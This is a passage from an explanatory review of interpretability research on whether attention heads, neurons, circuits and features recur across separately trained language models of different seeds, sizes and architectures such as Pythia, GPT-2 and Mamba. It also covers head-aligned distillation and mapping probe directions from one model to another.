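Pairing heads at random made the student worse than no training at all, so the added loss term isn't a general aid to learning. But random pairing is a weak baseline, because pulling a useful head towards an unrelated one could easily do harm. Aligning whole layers is a fairer comparison, because it uses the same kind of loss without pairing individual heads. Pairing matched heads beat it by 3 points on boxes and 2 on beliefs, though the 2-point difference could easily be chance.

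Better accuracy could come from a different mechanism, so the team also examined the smaller student on box prompts it hadn't seen in training. Average CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but the loss directly rewarded this similarity. Two other changes are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism because the loss didn't directly reward them. In three important pairs, the student heads' attention to the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on answers alone. The team also ranked heads by their causal effect on the answer. The correlation between the student's ranking and that of the paired teacher heads rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone.

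These results show that researchers can deliberately make a student's mechanism more like its teacher's, but not that a student can acquire a mechanism it lacks. Wadhwa and colleagues say their method needs a student that already has a weak version of the ability. In the smaller student, all 20 heads that mattered most at the last token belonged to its circuit before training. Some of the similarity may be inherited here too, because Meta made its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models by pruning an 8-billion-parameter one.

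DistilGPT-2 would be a harder test. It fails at identifying indirect objects, so ablating its heads reveals little about which ones to pair with the teacher's, but each can be paired with the teacher head it was initialized from. Researchers could align the student's heads 3.3 and 3.9 with the teacher's S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9, and 4.6 and 4.9 with the name-movers 9.6 and 9.9, then test whether the student learns to answer "Mary" faster than one trained only on the teacher's outputs.

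## Models trained separately: other seeds, sizes and architectures

The heads of DistilGPT-2 probably come from known heads in GPT-2, so researchers know where to look for a surviving mechanism. Heads in networks trained from separate random initializations have no shared origin, so a head's number in one network doesn't help researchers find its counterpart in another. When a company replaces a model with a newly trained one, an auditor can match the parts only by how they behave, and must first decide which similarities matter.

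### Five ways for two circuits to be the same

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats a finding about GPT-2 as an observation of one member of a large population of models that differ in architecture, starting weights or training data. The available models are not a representative sample of this population, because developers build and release models for their own reasons. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" between circuits to describe what might carry over from one model to another.

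| Axis | What two networks would share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job, wherever they are | Both have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | The point in training when a part appears | Both acquire these heads after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | The part's absolute or relative depth | Both have them about halfway up |
| Relational | How the part interacts with others | In both, these heads feed induction heads |
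| Configurational | A region or shape in weight or activation space | In both, the heads' weights lie in the same region |

Trott considers only the functional axis necessary for calling two circuits the same, though agreement on the other axes strengthens the case. The positional and relational axes correspond to location and wiring claims, and the configurational axis is closest to direction claims. Timing is separate, since two finished networks can contain the same mechanism even if they learned it at different points in training.

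Trott tested timing and position on previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. On a text of *n* tokens, a head's score was

*R* = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that token *i* gives to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. In all four sizes, the strongest head's score began to climb after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The training step alone explained 95 per cent of the variation in that score. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached a higher peak. Position was much less regular. In the smallest model, the head appeared in the third or the fourth layer depending on the seed, and across sizes there was only a loose tendency towards the middle layers.

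The timing can be compared only roughly, because the early checkpoints came at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. A head could appear almost twice as early in one network as in another and still be first detected at the same checkpoint. Trott also identified heads by their attention alone and did not ablate them, so the study doesn't show that they do the same job.

### Retraining the same architecture

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every head instead of one type. They used models with two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without MLPs, and trained each design with two optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights. They also trained GPT-2 small with each optimizer, making 26 configurations in all. They trained each smaller configuration 50 times and GPT-2 small five times per optimizer, producing 1,210 networks.

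For each head *h* in one network, they searched the same layer of every other network for the head *j* with the most similar attention pattern:

stability of *h* = average over the other networks of (max over *j* of *s*(*h*, *j*))

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the two heads' tables of attention weights, averaged over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer of the 8- and 12-layer models was usually 40 to 80 per cent of the way up, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing heads to match with heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly.

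One of the two optimizers, AdamW, applies a form of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It made heads clearly more reproducible in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, while perplexity hardly changed. Shallow models with MLPs gained little. A developer could therefore make findings about heads more likely to hold across separately trained models through a training choice that barely affects performance.

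The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every configuration, but Bali and colleagues measured its stability with CKA, which ignores rotations. Its scores therefore aren't strictly comparable with those for the heads, and a high CKA isn't evidence that a particular vector represents the same thing in both networks.

### What attention patterns leave out

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what the head copies or how later parts of the model use it. Matching heads by their attention patterns could therefore pair heads with opposite effects, such as GPT-2 small's name-mover head 9.9 and negative name-mover head 10.7, which both attend to the indirect object.

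Cosine similarity also gives the most weight to the tokens that receive the most attention, and these may matter least. Suppose two heads each give 70 per cent of their attention to the first token of a text and 30 per cent to one other token, which is different for each head. Their similarity is 0.49/0.58, or 0.84, although they agree only on the first token. A score of 0.70 is quite low by this standard. Many heads in GPT-2 do attend mostly to the first token, and they copy very little from it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that the vector a typical head of GPT-2 medium copies from the first token is about 19 times shorter than those it copies from other tokens.

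Matching each head to its closest counterpart creates another problem, because several heads can match the same one. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than heads in the middle layers do. A head with many near-duplicates is more likely to have a close match in another network, so some of the instability in the middle layers may only mean that the heads there are more specialised.

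Bali and colleagues also ablated heads to see whether the unstable ones mattered. The correlations within each layer were small and noisy, but unstable heads seemed to become more important in later layers. If this is right, researchers can't dismiss unstable heads as leftovers from training.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied a more specific task, working out which meaning of a word is intended. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The paper scored models by how well the distances between their representations of such uses predicted people's judgments of how related the meanings were. In all nine retrained copies of Pythia-14M, performance rose sharply at about the same point in training. The head that attended most strongly from the ambiguous word to the word that clarified it was in the third layer in about half the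 copies and in the fourth in the rest.

Rivière and Trott ran a causal test on the main version of Pythia-14M. Disabling the attention of two such heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original score than disabling other heads in the same layer. They did not repeat this on the nine copies, so the heads that moved between layers may or may not have the same causal role.

Giving heads in models of different sizes the same label, such as "disambiguation heads", can hide that some do something narrower than the label suggests. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in Pythia-14M attended mainly to "of", so it was largely a previous-token head. Pythia-410M had heads that still attended to "friendly", and some that worked whether the disambiguating word was a noun or a verb.

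Models can be compared without matching their individual heads, by looking at how the whole set of heads responds to different kinds of text. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated how small changes to each head's weights would affect the prediction of individual tokens. Their network had 16 heads and no MLPs, so every token in context received 16 numbers. They drew a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together. Renumbering the heads doesn't change the distances between tokens. Across four seeds, the same kinds of token, such as word endings and repeated phrases, occupied similar parts of the map. This is evidence that the heads of a very small model take on similar sets of functions in each training run, though the researchers judged the resemblance mostly by eye.

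### Neurons that reappear

Gurnee and colleagues' main question was whether single neurons recur. They took five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seeds, and ran them on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of the others. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

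excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) passed. The share was also 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M, but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. They had kept the architecture and data the same to give neurons the best chance of matching, so these shares are probably close to upper limits for models that differ more.

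Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to medical text, to a token's position, or to a comma just before the current token. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a neuron that responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. The most common kind responded to one word or part of a word and was usually in the first two layers. Matches of this kind across models are not very surprising, because all the models receive text split into the same tokens, and a neuron near the input needs to do little more than recognise a single token.

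General patterns recurred much more widely than individual neurons. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, became common after about the middle layer. In the last layers, neurons that lower such probabilities were more common. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters were arranged in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues also described the confidence neurons that stop working when LayerNorm is removed, and researchers have since found these in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models. An auditor with a new model could reasonably look for such neurons in its last layers, but would still have to identify them.

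Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five small models through training. They compared models in pairs instead of averaging, and the share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 per cent a quarter of the way through training to 5.7 per cent at three quarters. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the threshold. At three quarters of training, it was 11.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent with a threshold of 0.6.

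Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed almost nothing. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small works nearly as well without 94 per cent of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The researchers also call the non-universal neurons a control group, so perhaps they zeroed only a sample. If that sample was the same size as the universal group, the result is good evidence that universal neurons matter more than average, but not that the rest are unimportant.

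### The same circuit with different heads

Neurons and heads might change while the circuit they form stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads often changed function. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped promoting the next item in sequences such as "11, 12", just as head 11.0 started doing so. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

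For the indirect object task, Tigges and colleagues measured whether three links in the circuit survived these changes:

1. The name-movers and copy-suppression heads affect the answer directly.
2. The S-inhibition heads affect the name-movers.
3. The induction and duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads.

For each link, they divided the effect of ablating the heads in question by the effect of ablating every head that could have played that role. The ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the first link. Once the circuit had formed, the ratios stayed fairly steady at every model size from 160 million parameters up.

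Tigges and colleagues describe this as a stable algorithm, but the ratios measure which groups of heads influence which others, so they more directly support the claim that the wiring is stable. They don't show, for example, whether the S-inhibition heads rely more on the repeated name's position or on the name itself. This could change during training while all three links remained.

The wiring also differed. Pythia-160M used no duplicate-token heads on this task, though the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that earlier parts of the network already favour. In GPT-2 small, where researchers call them negative name-movers, they work against the right answer, but in Pythia they help, because they mostly lower the score of the wrong name. Whether these heads help or hurt thus depends on what earlier parts have written to the residual stream. This fits Sun and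 Toneva's finding that models seem to share much less of an interpretation across the GPT-2 and Pythia families than within each one.

A more automatic approach is to search each model for a circuit and compare the lists of connections, but many of those connections wouldn't reappear in a second search of the same model. When Makou and colleagues ran their searches of Pythia-70M three times, 87 per cent of the connections specific to one group of tokens turned up only once. Of the connections shared by all five groups, 82 per cent turned up all three times, compared with 60 per cent in Pythia-410M. A comparison of two models should therefore include only the connections that recur within each.

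Even the connections and components that remain may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs overlap between tasks as unrelated as addition and answering science questions, whereas circuits made of single neurons are specific to their tasks. If two unrelated tasks in one model share many components, finding similar components in two models is weak evidence that the models run the same algorithm.

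### Transformers and Mamba

All the models discussed so far are transformers. Mamba has no attention heads, so it is a good test of whether features depend on how a network moves information. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) trained SAEs on Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m and compared their features on 10 million tokens using Jaccard similarity, the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. Nagaraj found no systematic difference between the architectures, and 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features were towards the well-matched end of the scale.

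That figure is too high to accept without further checks. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, two SAEs trained on the same activations from one model, with different random starts, matched on only 30 to 42 per cent of their features. Their test compared directions and was probably stricter, but two architectures should hardly agree more closely than two analyses of one network. Matching Mamba's features against those of an untrained transformer would be a useful control. If nearly all of them still matched, the test would be too lenient to reveal a difference.

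*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports almost the opposite. It finds a similarity of 0.78 between the activations of Mamba and a transformer, but only 0.23 between their functions, and it classes just 5 per cent of features as transferable. The two papers need not conflict, because features could respond to much the same text in both models and still have different effects on later computation.

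Comparing feature counts between models also requires SAEs of the same size. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) compares a Mamba model with a transformer on market data and counts the features that respond selectively to the state of the market. An earlier version reported 283 for Mamba and 170 for the transformer, using SAEs of different dimensions. With matched SAEs the counts were 115 and 20 out of 1,024, and the paper withdrew the earlier figures along with its claim that Mamba's architecture was superior. Both models classified the state of the market no better than chance, so Mamba's extra features gave it no advantage on that test.

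### Carrying a direction across with a learned map

An auditor who has found a useful direction in an old model may not want to search for it again in the new one. Since the two models have different coordinates, the direction needs translating. The simplest approach is to run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix *M* that predicts the new model's activations from the old model's:

*x*(new) ≈ *x*(old) *M*

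If the fit is good, adding a steering vector *v* to the old model should correspond to adding *vM* to the new one. But *M* converts probes from the new model to the old, because a probe with weights *u* on the new model gives the score *x*(new)*u*, which is approximately *x*(old)*Mu*. To use the old model's alarm on the new model, the auditor would need a second map that predicts old activations from new ones, and could then apply the alarm to the predicted activations.

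There is some reason to expect such maps to work. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research, mostly on image models, in which different networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions. Some of those researchers used a linear map to join the first part of one network to the last part of another, and lost little performance. The residual stream was also stable in Bali and colleagues' retrained models, which suggests that much of the information is arranged similarly.

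A good overall fit doesn't guarantee that the map preserves any particular direction. If the feature behind an alarm accounts for 0.1 per cent of the variation in activations, a map that reproduces 95 per cent of the variation could miss it completely. The map also depends on the texts used to fit it. If all the false statements in those texts were about politics, the map might translate the old model's direction for falsehood into the new model's direction for politics. The alarm would then still catch false statements about politics but miss those about chemistry.

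A successful intervention after translation isn't conclusive either, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved in *Parasite Features* that even an invertible linear map can connect directions that are unrelated inside the network. The auditor should therefore fit the map on ordinary text, test it on new examples of the property, and compare it with a probe trained directly on the new model.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

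In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow and learn from more data, even when some learn from images and others from text. If they are right, translation between models should become easier. Trott notes that the hypothesis might also lead us to expect larger and better language models to share more mechanisms.

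*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tested a weaker claim, that models converge on the same outputs. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of models trained from five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The models grew more alike until about step 256, as they all learned how common each word is. They then drew apart until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models ended further apart than they had started.

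The loss fell throughout, so each model kept getting better at predicting text even as the seeds diverged. Separately trained models compute somewhat different functions, especially for rare words, so they don't quite fit the argument from multiple realizability, which concerns different realizers of the same function. Some differences in their mechanisms may come with differences in behaviour.

Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the gradual rise in learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases. The same caution applies to Trott's previous-token heads, which appeared at about the same time in models with similar training schedules.

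The evidence on size is mixed. Outputs converge more in larger models, and Trott found that the growth of previous-token attention was more similar in pairs of larger models. But Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers diverged more in deeper models, and universal neurons were rarer in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. Size probably doesn't explain the difference in neurons, since Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size but its share of universal neurons is low, like GPT-2 medium's. These results count against extending the hypothesis to circuits, but they don't refute it, because it concerns what models represent and not which components carry out the computation.

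### Three questions about code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) argues that the question of universality has no single answer. It compares two code models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. Programming languages suit this comparison because their grammar supplies a list of concepts in advance, and researchers can measure each concept the same way in both models.

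For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote one set of prompts that used it and another in which the keyword appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment. The concept fraction is the share of the neurons active on every prompt in the first set that are not also active on every prompt in the second. If 200 neurons are active on every prompt with a "for" loop, and 150 of them are also active on every prompt with "for" elsewhere, the fraction is 0.25.

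| Question | Do the models agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What gets dedicated neurons? | Largely | Rankings of constructs correlate at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust |
| Where is the signal cleanest? | No | Layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek |
| How does the circuit grow? | No | For six simple Python keywords, an early spike in Qwen and a smooth climb from layers 10 to 12 in DeepSeek |

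Wilam concludes that researchers can reuse a list of concepts from one model as a starting point for another, but must locate the circuits again in each new model. On this view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right about which concepts models represent but wrong about how models organise them.

The second and third answers depend partly on how Wilam defined an active neuron. Wilam used an activation cut-off of 0.5 in both models. But activation sizes can differ between models and layers without any difference in function, as the rescaling of ReLU neurons illustrates. More neurons would pass the cut-off in a layer with larger activations, and nearly every neuron in Qwen's late layers passed it. Wilam therefore bases the claim about growth on the early layers.

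Wilam also warns that a probe tuned to a fixed depth in one model would target the wrong layers in the other. The study's own probe results suggest this warning is too pessimistic for reading information. In Qwen, probes distinguished a real construct from a stray keyword at least 97.6 per cent of the time at every layer. The best layer for an intervention may still differ, because a network can hold information in many places but use it in only a few.

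The only causal evidence comes from Qwen on Python. Wilam removed the neurons dedicated to each construct and tested whether this harmed predictions involving the construct more than it harmed predictions with a stray keyword, and more than removing random neurons did. Four constructs passed clearly, two narrowly, and "break" failed because removing random neurons had a larger effect. Without a similar test in DeepSeek, the agreement about which constructs get dedicated neurons doesn't establish that those neurons have the same function in both models.

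### How shared data can imitate a shared mechanism

Wilam found that the concept fraction depends largely on how ambiguous a keyword is. "For" is a common English word, so seeing it in a file is weak evidence of a loop. Both models' training data and the test prompts contained this ambiguity, so the models could rank the constructs similarly even if they processed loops quite differently.

The same problem affects every comparison in this section. A model that predicts text well has to pick up whatever in the text helps prediction, such as the language, the subject or whether a word has appeared before. If a neuron in each of two models responds to French, their activations will correlate because both follow the text. The correlation doesn't show how either neuron detects French or what the rest of its network does with the result.

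For example, two kinds of small network, clock and pizza networks, both place their inputs on circles but combine those features differently. Comparing only their input features would have shown a good match.

Most of the studies can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of the architecture or the training process. Gurnee and colleagues trained their five GPT-2 models from different seeds but on the same text, and the Pythia models of different sizes also share a dataset with each other. Comparing different architectures doesn't solve the problem if the data stay the same. Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m were both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, so shared data could explain most of the matches Nagaraj found. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results might be limited to the Pythia family, whose models share an architecture and training set-up.

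Models trained on different languages offer a better comparison. According to Trott, Ruochen Zhang and colleagues found analogous circuit structures in such models. Shared vocabulary can't explain the similarity, though the languages may share grammatical patterns that favour the same solution. Tigges and colleagues' ablations are stronger evidence of shared circuit structure than correlated activations would be, because two networks can respond similarly to the same text even if the parts within each network affect each other differently.

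A cleaner experiment would train a transformer and a Mamba model on each of two collections of text with little in common. Researchers could find the signal for name order in each model and swap it between sentences, as Makelov and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. If a feature appeared in both models trained on one collection and in neither of the others, the data would be the likely cause. If the swap changed the answer in the same way in all four models, that would be evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on the particular text or the architecture, although it could still depend on regularities common to all English.
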